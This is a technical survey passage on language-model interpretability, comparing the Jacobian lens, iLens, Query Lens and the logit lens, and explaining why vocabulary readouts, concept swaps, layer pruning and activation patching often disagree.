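Here $m(v)$ is the average size of the final layer's response to a push along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the response stays the same from one later position to the next, and context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high if it stays the same from text to text. The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and texts.

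Suppose an editor is comparing two directions, one with $m = 10$, $\rho_\tau = 0.9$ and $\rho_c = 0.1$, and another with $m = 2$ and both coherences at 0.9. The lens gives the first a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 1.62, although the first has five times the effect on a typical text. Low context coherence can have simple causes. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process the same features differently.

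They tested the theory on small transformers trained to track several hidden variables, whose persistence, rate of change and dependence on context they could set. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run, though less clearly when they varied context dependence. In four open language models, the lens's leading directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions did. The formula does not include the share of variance that a direction explains, which fits a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that combinations of a few lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

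Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that, on Qwen3-8B, a small minority of the position pairs in the average supplies most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbor, and others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Rebuilding the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs raised its score for showing intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only the largest 1% lowered the score to 16.5, so the weaker pairs contained some useful signal along with the noise.

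Yan and colleagues also prove that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from the earlier layer to the later one. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because of outlier coordinates like those that distort the logit lens. Yan and colleagues found that the average Jacobian and the fitted slope differ more at earlier layers.

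The difference between the average Jacobian and the best-fitting line matters for large edits. Suppose a later layer computes $h^3$, and $h$ is always either −1 or 1. The slope is 3 at both points, so the average Jacobian is 3, while the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. The Jacobian is correct for a tiny push. But moving $h$ from −1 to 1 changes the output by 2, as the fitted line predicts, and not by the 6 that the Jacobian implies. Exchanging one concept for another is more like this full move than a tiny push.

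### Which lens recovers unspoken concepts?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept that is not in the prompt and is not the next word. In one prompt, the model must identify a planet as Mars before it can give the planet's color. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results over many values of $k$. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for arithmetic, poetry, misspellings and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last.

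The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens lies mainly in the middle of the network. On the planet question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah". *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a smaller difference when it used both lenses to look for answers that Minerva-7B represents but does not give. Between 61% and 94% of depth, the Jacobian lens detected such an answer on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. At other depths, the Jacobian lens led by two or three prompts.

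The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network it did worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer.

This affects how to interpret a replication attempt that at first seems to refute the Jacobian lens. An independent researcher fitted the lens to two sizes of GPT-2 and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, measuring how highly each ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, its median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

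Next-token rank is not a fair test of concept recovery. A lens that showed "Mars" while the model was preparing to write "red" would score poorly even though it had found the concept, and the original paper reports the same weakness in Claude. The researcher also measured how much probability the lens gave to the tokens that actually appeared one to five places later. A lens built partly from effects on later positions might be expected to do well on this measure, but in the small model it gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. This doesn't test concept recovery either, because words a few places ahead in ordinary text are seldom the concept a model is working with.

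The replication better shows how fragile the average can be. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the lens improved its typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. A few unusual positions had evidently distorted the matrix, which can happen with any average dominated by a small minority of terms. Whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts in GPT-2 remains untested.

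On other models, a fairer measure gives a mixed result. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, used five kinds of text prompt, most of them adapted from the original paper, and recorded how often the target concept was among the top ten tokens. The figures are percentages averaged over layers:

| Model | Logit lens, all tasks | Jacobian lens, all tasks | Logit lens, two-step questions | Jacobian lens, two-step questions |
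|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 20.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 5.5 | 18.4 |

The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on two-step questions in all five models, but the logit lens had the better overall average in three of them. Gurnee and colleagues used a different measure, which required a concept to appear at at least one layer, while an average over layers gives a higher score to a lens that shows the concept at more layers. An editor looking for a hidden intermediate step has good reason to prefer the Jacobian lens, but for other kinds of concept the choice depends on the model.

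### Swapping and removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens by intervening on running models. To exchange concept $s$ for concept $t$, they form a matrix $M = [d_s\ d_t]$ from the two lens vectors and compute coordinates $c = M^{+}h$, where $M^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. These coordinates say how much of each vector best accounts for the stream. They then swap the two numbers and write the result back:

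$$h \leftarrow h + M\,(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$$

The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" at all positions changes the answer to "6", although neither animal is named in the prompt. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

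In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the lens vector for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of "8", since both swaps should then have taken effect at the same depth. The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the reproducible part changed the answer in 61% of trials, even though it usually held only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%. On two-step questions, removing a lens vector disturbed the output about twice as much as removing a vector from the older lenses.

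Reusing one swap across different questions was less reliable. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swap failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so an editor could treat a weak readout as a warning sign before choosing a direction.

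A concept's strong presence in the readout doesn't guarantee that editing it will change every behavior that depends on it, either. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the residual stream. The model switched to French answers when asked which language the passage was in or to name a famous author in that language, but it kept writing Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" ranked highly in the readout in both cases. The model also broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the readout, and swapping the numbers had no effect on where it broke them. Suppressing a concept's lens vector may therefore stop a model from naming the concept without changing other behavior that depends on the same information.

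Larger removals damaged some abilities much more than others. At each position, over a band of layers, the researchers removed the stream's components along the ten most active lens vectors, sparing tokens that the model was likely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing dropped below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yet scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on sentiment classification hardly changed. Someone who checked a weight edit along lens vectors with a benchmark like MMLU could therefore conclude that it was harmless when it had badly damaged the model's ability to reason without writing out the steps.

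In one experiment that did change weights, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. On a separate test without interruptions, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more often than before. Removing 176 related lens vectors while the model ran returned the score to 0.22. The same removal left the score of the model without this training at 0.25. The lens thus identified much of the new weights' effect, but the weight changes came from ordinary training rather than from the lens.

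### Errors that matter more when intervening

Gurnee and colleagues name several limits. Each lens vector corresponds to one token, so "prompt injection" appears only as "prompt" and "injection", and some concepts may have no recognizable token. The readout lists concepts but doesn't show how they relate to one another. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or whether the averaged matrix fails to decode it.

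The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request. Nanda accepts the paper's central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared format which the lens partly decodes, but expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Each lens vector is a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses, so removing it removes only part of the concept. Pushing harder in the opposite direction compensates for this, but also increases the push along the erroneous part of the vector.

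In an experiment by Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" at ambiguous sentences. Removing the vectors for these phrases had little effect, but pushing against them, at the greatest strength that still left the text coherent, made the model miss puns more often. They tuned that strength for each prompt, which is possible in a running model but not with a weight edit.

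Their wider replication on the same model only partly succeeded. Tests with misspellings and other languages worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker than Claude. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related in this model. In that case, a successful swap of "France" wouldn't show that the model computes "Paris" from it. Nanda concludes that the lens is more useful for generating hypotheses than for validating them, but a weight edit based on a readout depends on the hypothesis being correct.

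### iLens: running the later layers

iLens, proposed by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, runs the later layers instead of approximating them with a matrix, and it needs no fitting. It takes the residual-stream vector at one position and passes it through all the remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position. The MLP blocks work normally, except that iLens gradually scales down the updates in the last fifth of the network, which tend to turn the vector into a next-token prediction. iLens then applies the usual normalization and unembedding. Because no information can enter from the rest of the prompt, whatever the readout shows must have come from the chosen vector.

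On the text tasks in the table above, iLens averaged between 19.7% and 29.4%, higher than the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on all five models, though the Jacobian lens did better on two-step questions in Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo 3 7B. iLens had a larger lead on images. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, it recovered 54.7% of visual concepts, compared with 21.1% for the logit lens and 13.3% for the Jacobian lens. Much early-layer content evidently takes nonlinear processing to decode, which a single matrix cannot do.

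For editing, iLens extends the isolated path to the position where the model will answer, letting the tokens in between interact. Let $S_c(h)$ be the log-odds of concept $c$ at the end of that path, $g$ its gradient with respect to $h$, and $S^*$ the log-odds that the editor wants. The edit is

$$\Delta h = \frac{S^* - S_c(h)}{\|g\|^2 + \epsilon}\; g$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the path were linear, this would be essentially the shortest change that reaches the target. To replace one concept with another, iLens first lowers the old one toward a probability of 1% and then raises the new one toward 99%. It puts the edited vector back into the ordinary model, with attention restored, and measures the output there.

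Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared this with the coordinate swap, and with versions of both lenses that use the same gradient rule. The score is half the gap between the change in how often the new concept reaches the top ten and the corresponding change for the old one, in percentage points, averaged over layers and four tasks:

| Model | Logit lens with gradient rule | Jacobian lens swap | Jacobian lens with gradient rule | iLens |
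|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.1 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 36.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 26.6 |

With the same gradient rule, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on four of the five models, and iLens beat both on all five. The swap's low scores don't contradict its success on Claude, because each edit here changed only one layer and the average includes layers where no edit works well. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts across a band of layers at once.

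All these edits change activations and leave the model's weights frozen. iLens gets its advantage from computing a new gradient for each text, which a weight edit cannot do. A weight edit could reproduce the change on one text $x$ by adding $D = \Delta h / a_i(x)$ to a neuron's output vector. On another text $y$, the edit would then add $\frac{a_i(y)}{a_i(x)}\Delta h$, even if the gradient there pointed in a different direction. The method's results don't measure how often that would help or do harm.

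### Choosing layers to delete

Deleting layers to make a model smaller and faster is a permanent change, and Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, used the Jacobian lens to decide which ones to delete. The simpler score they started from, Block Influence, compares the residual stream before and after each layer:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_{l-1},\, h_l)\big]$$

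A layer that barely rotates the stream gets a low score and is among the first to go. But later layers may amplify a small rotation. The new score therefore measures the angle after the lens's matrix has carried both vectors to the final layer:

$$\mathrm{JBI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(J_l h_{l-1},\, J_l h_l)\big]$$

A variant goes on to the vocabulary by applying the unembedding as well. Lemoi and colleagues also tried ranking layers by magnitude alone, meaning the size of each layer's update after multiplication by $J_l$. The table gives average accuracy in percent, over up to 18 tasks, after deleting eight layers:

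| Model | Intact | Block Influence | Magnitude after $J_l$ | Angle after $J_l$ | Angle after $J_l$ and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 58.1 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 44.7 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 55.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | 60.0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 50.6 | 50.7 |

Measuring the angle at the final layer saved about 7 points on Qwen and Llama and 19 on Gemma. In Gemma, Block Influence selected some of layers 20 to 28 for deletion. These layers barely rotate the residual stream, but deleting just one of them can multiply perplexity by as much as 20. The final-layer score did not select them.

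Magnitude alone did worse than Block Influence on all three models. It favored deleting early layers, including some the models cannot work without, so a small average effect on the final layer was a poor indication that a layer was safe to remove. Early updates may be small in absolute terms but large relative to the stream they modify, which Block Influence takes into account because it is based on an angle. Averaging may also have cancelled effects that differ from text to text.

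The last column matters most for vocabulary readouts. Adding the unembedding did not clearly improve accuracy over stopping at the final layer, and on Qwen and Llama it erased nearly all of the advantage over Block Influence. These permanent changes improved because of the estimate of how later layers transform a vector, which did not require anyone to read a list of tokens.

Deleting whole layers is also a much less targeted change than rewriting one neuron. The tests measured general ability rather than whether a chosen behavior changed while others stayed the same. Lemoi and colleagues compared their scores only with Block Influence. Other pruning methods delete each layer in turn and measure the damage directly. This requires a separate run over the data for every layer but doesn't depend on an average Jacobian.

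## Why readouts and activation patching disagree

Vocabulary readouts and activation patching often identify different components as important. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranked the attention heads of two models by how strongly their outputs project onto the correct answer, then ranked them again by patching one head at a time. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B, so an editor who chose heads from one list would not have edited most of the heads on the other. Much of the disagreement comes from later layers, which can respond both to what a component writes and to its removal.

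### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the two quantities that readouts and activation patching measure. A component's total effect on a token's logit is the change when a researcher replaces the component's output and lets every later layer recompute. Its direct effect is the change when the researcher makes the same replacement but holds all other components at their original outputs. Applying the logit lens to a component's output gives the component's direct contribution to the logit, as long as the scale of the final normalization stays fixed.

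With that scale fixed, the logit is a sum of one term per component. If someone changes component $c$, the total effect is therefore

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_t = \Delta_c + \sum_{k\ \text{after}\ c} \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in what component $k$ itself adds to the logit of token $t$. The term $\Delta_c$ is the direct effect, and the sum is the effect through later layers.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", and a later MLP layer responds to the head's output by subtracting 3. Removing the head takes away both contributions, so the logit changes by −2 + 3 = +1. An editor who deleted this head because "Paris" tops its token list would raise the odds of "Paris" by a factor of about 2.7.

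Now suppose a head's output has zero projection on "Paris" but activates a later neuron that adds 4 to the "Paris" logit. Removing the head lowers that logit by 4, which divides the odds of "Paris" by about 55. An editor who saw only the head's token list would have no reason to examine the head.

A backup component produces a different kind of disagreement. Suppose one head adds 2, and a second head, which normally contributes nothing, adds 1.4 when the first is removed. Removing the first head then lowers the total by only 0.6.

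| Case | Readout of the head | Change in later layers after removal | Total change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later layer overcorrects | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| The head triggers a later neuron | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| A backup head takes over | +2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

The overcorrecting layer and the triggered neuron already affect the answer in the unmodified model, so a readout of the head only partly explains how the model normally reaches that answer. The backup head acts only after the original head is removed, so in that case the readout correctly describes normal operation and fails only to predict the effect of removal.

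### Heads that erase what an earlier head wrote

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output later heads remove in ordinary use. Direct logit attribution is the name for projecting a single component's output onto the vocabulary. They studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers, and tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio

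$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 in the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

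To check whether these six heads were reacting to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the values the six heads read. The ratio after the third layer's attention block then stayed at 0.91, so the erasure depended mostly on the early head's output.

A readout counts contributions from the early head that the later heads cancel. On samples from the training data, Janiak and colleagues measured how much the early head and the later heads each appeared to contribute to the gap between the model's top two next tokens. The contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the later heads cancelled on average about 61% of what the early head appeared to add.

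They also built prompts on which the readout overstates the early head's role. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the readout scores the early head's output higher for "bottom" than for "top". But the head's score hardly changed across 300 trials in which they replaced its input with unrelated text. The head wrote much the same vector whatever the text, so it could not have derived "bottom" from the cupboard sentence. The same replacement sharply changed the scores of other heads with high readouts on these prompts.

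This is one head in a small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the prompts to mislead the readout. It still shows the risk of choosing a component to edit from its token list alone. Rewriting this head to suppress "bottom" would mostly change a signal that the third layer removes anyway, and it could disrupt whatever the second layer uses the signal for. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a readout on prompts with different correct answers, where a constant contribution tends to average out, and combining it with activation patching.

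### Copy suppression

In other cases, the correction depends on the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

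McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helped most, and 80% of the samples fit this description. The weights also supported it. For about 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When the researchers removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

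Most of this head's effect on the model's loss is direct, so a vocabulary readout describes the head well. But readouts of the earlier components that promote "love" are misleading, because part of their contribution never reaches the output. How much is lost depends on whether "love" has already appeared in the text. A weight edit that makes an early layer promote a word should therefore work better when the word hasn't yet appeared, even if the edited component has the same readout either way.

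### Self-repair after ablation

McGrath and colleagues compared readouts with ablations across every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. On most prompts and at most layers, the ablation did less damage than the readout implied. One would expect it to do at least as much, since it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures agreed well only near the output.

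Later layers were making up for the loss. For example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, also lowered it less when there was less to counteract. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The "Hydra effect" in the title is this compensation, named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. An earlier hypothesis had attributed such backups to dropout.

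The early layers showed the opposite disagreement. Like the head that triggers a later neuron, they contributed almost nothing directly, but ablating them had large total effects. An editor who ranked this model's layers by their readouts would have underrated the layers that the rest of the computation depends on.

McDougall and colleagues traced part of the compensation in GPT-2 Small to copy suppression. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary gives something to John, and three heads supply most of the answer by copying "John". When the researchers removed these heads, two heads that suppress copying had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the recovery. Other heads, called backup heads, started copying the name themselves. They responded in nearly the same way when the researchers removed the part of the signal along the unembedding vector for "John", so the information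 that activates them lies mostly in directions that a readout of that token does not show.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended these tests to individual heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\mathrm{logit} - \Delta_c$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. On a million tokens of text, some self-repair occurred for many heads in Pythia-1B, and the pattern held across model families. But the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of removal, and in some cases the model did better without the head. A standard adjustment for self-repair therefore cannot correct a readout.

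Some of the repair, perhaps 30%, involves no reaction by later heads or neurons at all. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal of a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_c$$

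If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 15, removing it leaves 14.5 before rescaling. If the removal also makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit becomes 14.79. The total loss is then only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

### Corrections between neighboring layers

Self-repair appears when someone damages the model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers also partly reverse each other in normal use. They compared the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighboring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers farther apart did not. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern,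 so it differs from the copy suppression in GPT-2 Small.

To test whether the earlier layer causes the opposition, Patrawala and colleagues scaled its contribution up or down before it reached the next layer. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the scaling. They then used the next layer's Jacobian to find which directions that layer opposes. Along many of the earlier layer's strongest directions, the next layer responded to a small push with close to −1 times that push, nearly cancelling it. Along others, the response was about +0.5 times the push, increasing it by about half.

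Two edits with the same token projection can therefore have very different effects. If $u_t^\top D$ is 2 for both, but the next layer cancels one $D$ and amplifies the other, the signals passed to the following layer have projections of about 0 and 3, counting only the part of the response along $D$. The size of an edit also matters, because the next layer's correction begins to weaken once the earlier layer's contribution exceeds about twice its normal size. A small trial edit might do almost nothing, while a larger one in the same direction might suddenly take effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could be why steering a model often takes very strong interventions, but they did not test that or edit any weights.

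### Query Lens

Much of the disagreement comes from later layers, so one remedy is to include their responses in the readout. The Jacobian lens does this by averaging Jacobians over many texts. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Jacobians from a reference text and applies them to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a vector that detects it and a vector $v_i$ that it contributes to the sum.

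To find the tokens that a feature in layer $l$ promotes, Query Lens computes

$$s = W_U \Big[\prod_{k>l} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\Big] v_i$$

where $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ are the Jacobians of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path to the output. The term with only identity matrices is the logit lens. A term such as $J_M^5$ stands for the path on which the MLP block in layer 5 reads the feature and writes a response.

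Lee and colleagues compared both lenses with the effects of steering. They set a feature to several fixed strengths after each of 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The output score is the percentage of these tokens that also appeared in the lens's top 25. They also had GPT-5-nano rate how clearly each lens's list centered on one theme, on a scale from 0 to 10.

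| Model | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens | Coherence, logit lens | Coherence, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 15.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 7.0 |

Query Lens did better throughout, especially for features far from the output, but the gain in accuracy was modest. On GPT-2 Small, it identified an average of about 3.8 of the 25 promoted tokens, versus 3.1 for the logit lens, and on the two largest models the confidence intervals overlapped. On Qwen3-1.7B, the lists became much more coherent but still missed over 90% of the tokens that steering promoted. An editor who trusts a list more because its tokens share a theme could easily overestimate how well it predicts the effect of an edit. Steering with a fixed strength can also change activations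 by a large amount, and a Jacobian only roughly predicts the effect of large changes.

The method improved more at predicting what activates a feature. A second version carries the feature's detecting vector back to the input and scores token substitutions by how strongly they would activate the feature. On GPT-2 Small, its top 25 tokens included 39% of those that most strongly activated features in real sentences, compared with 12% for the better of two logit-lens versions. On the other three models, it covered 14% to 22%, compared with 2% to 4%. A similar calculation could help predict a neuron's coefficient $a_i(x)$, and therefore which texts an edit to that neuron will affect, but Lee and colleagues tested only sparse-autoencoder features and a related kind of learned feature.

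They also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace, and suggest that these subspaces could be useful for editing. As evidence, they fitted low-rank linear maps from features to the later layers' responses and found that maps ending at the same layer had overlapping column spaces. But a map's column space contains the responses that the layer writes. The row space determines what the layer reads, so the overlap is better evidence about where layers write than about which features they ignore.

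### Heads that a linear readout can miss

A component can also influence the answer through a computation that no fixed linear map reproduces. Suppose a later neuron adds $4\max(0, h-1)$ to the logit of "Yuki", where $h$ is the signal it receives, and a head supplies $h = 2$. The neuron then adds 4. It would add nothing if the head were removed or supplied only $h = 1$. No single linear weight for $h$ gives the right contribution at both $h = 1$ and $h = 2$. Based on the slope measured on this text, which is 4, removing the head should lower the logit by 8, twice the actual drop.

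*Logit-Contribution Scoring* acknowledges that its scores miss heads whose output matches the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. The tuned lens also misses these heads, and the paper names activation patching as the standard way to find them. It describes such heads as a possibility but does not identify an example.

The method nevertheless found heads that matter. The task was to answer questions about a single fact hidden in a long text, which required understanding the fact's meaning and not just matching words. The method scored each head by how much it wrote toward the answer when reading the fact, minus how much it did so when reading the rest of the text. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 random heads had little effect. Heads that wrote toward the answer mainly from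 the rest of the text also had large projections, but disabling them barely affected the results. A large projection was therefore not enough to show that retrieval depended on a head, because the source of the information also mattered.

The top heads were thus necessary as a group, even though few of them ranked highly when patched individually. Backup heads could explain this, since they can compensate for the loss of one head but not of fifty. In Gemma 3 12B, however, the projection also selected first-layer heads that patching did not. The study offers two explanations, but its results don't show which is correct. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, which would make the readout wrong, or parallel heads may compensate when one is missing, which would make the patching result misleading.

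### Scoring readouts by intervention

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes evaluating readouts by the interventions they support. It compares the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes (classifiers trained to detect a chosen concept in a model's activations). The evaluation is meant to check whether an explanation is correct by changing what it describes, and to measure how useful each method is for steering the model's representations and text.

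An intervention needs a way to turn a changed explanation back into an internal vector. Sparse autoencoders come with one, but lenses and probes do not. For the tuned lens, the study uses the pseudo-inverse of the whole projection. Leaving out normalization and the lens's constant term, let $W = W_U A_l$, so that $z = W h$ lists the token scores of the residual stream $h$. To promote token $i$, one sets its score to a multiple of the highest score present and maps the list back:

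$$z_i' = \alpha \max(z), \qquad h' = W^{+} z'$$

Scaling by the highest score adapts the intervention to each text, as iLens also does.

A vocabulary contains many more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so no vector can change one token's score while leaving every other score alone. The pseudo-inverse used in the step back gives the closest achievable change. If $W$ has full rank, the chosen token's score changes on average by only a fraction $d/V$ of the requested amount, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. For the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, that is roughly 3%. A noticeable effect may therefore require a large $\alpha$, which also changes the scores of related tokens and can make the text less coherent. Success in promoting a word is informative only if these side effects are also measured.

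Pushing a vector along the direction that a readout identifies is closer to editing than comparing token lists is, because the changed vector passes through all the remaining layers. If the test works, the direction has the total effect that the readout suggested. But this doesn't show that the model was already using the direction, which an editor needs to know to remove an existing behavior.

### Where patching goes wrong

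An intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda give an example from the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalization can respond to an ablation. Zeroing one head's output sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it, because the change in the overall scale outweighed the loss. The choice of ablation affects how common such changes are. For another head in the same model, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing its output shrank the scale every time, while replacing it with an output from other text did so about 91% of the time.

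Patching only part of a vector creates a separate problem. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) cite work by Makelov and colleagues to say that such patches can act through dormant pathways. These are routes to the output that the model was not using to distinguish the prompts. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is −1 for France and +1 for Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the answer but is 0 for both countries.

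Replacing the whole French activation, $(-1, 0)$, with the Italian one, $(1, 0)$, correctly leaves the answer unchanged, because the output depends only on the second coordinate. Replacing only the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ turns the French activation into $(0, 1)$. This changes the answer because the patch converts a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. A researcher could conclude that the diagonal stores the country, although the model never used it that way. Swapping concepts along lens vectors carries a similar risk, since a noisy lens vector may mix a direction that only varies with the concept with one that affects the output.

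Kadu and colleagues study a limitation that remains even when each patch replaces a component's whole output. Suppose that heads $A$ and $B$ start with outputs $a = b = 0$, and that changing $A$ does not affect $B$. Consider two possible rules for how they determine a logit:

$$y = a + b \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = a + b + 5ab$$

Setting $a$ or $b$ alone to 1 gives $y = 1$ under both rules. Only setting both to 1 distinguishes the rules, giving 2 under one and 7 under the other. Many weight edits change several neurons together, so adding up the results of individual patches could badly misjudge an edit's effect.

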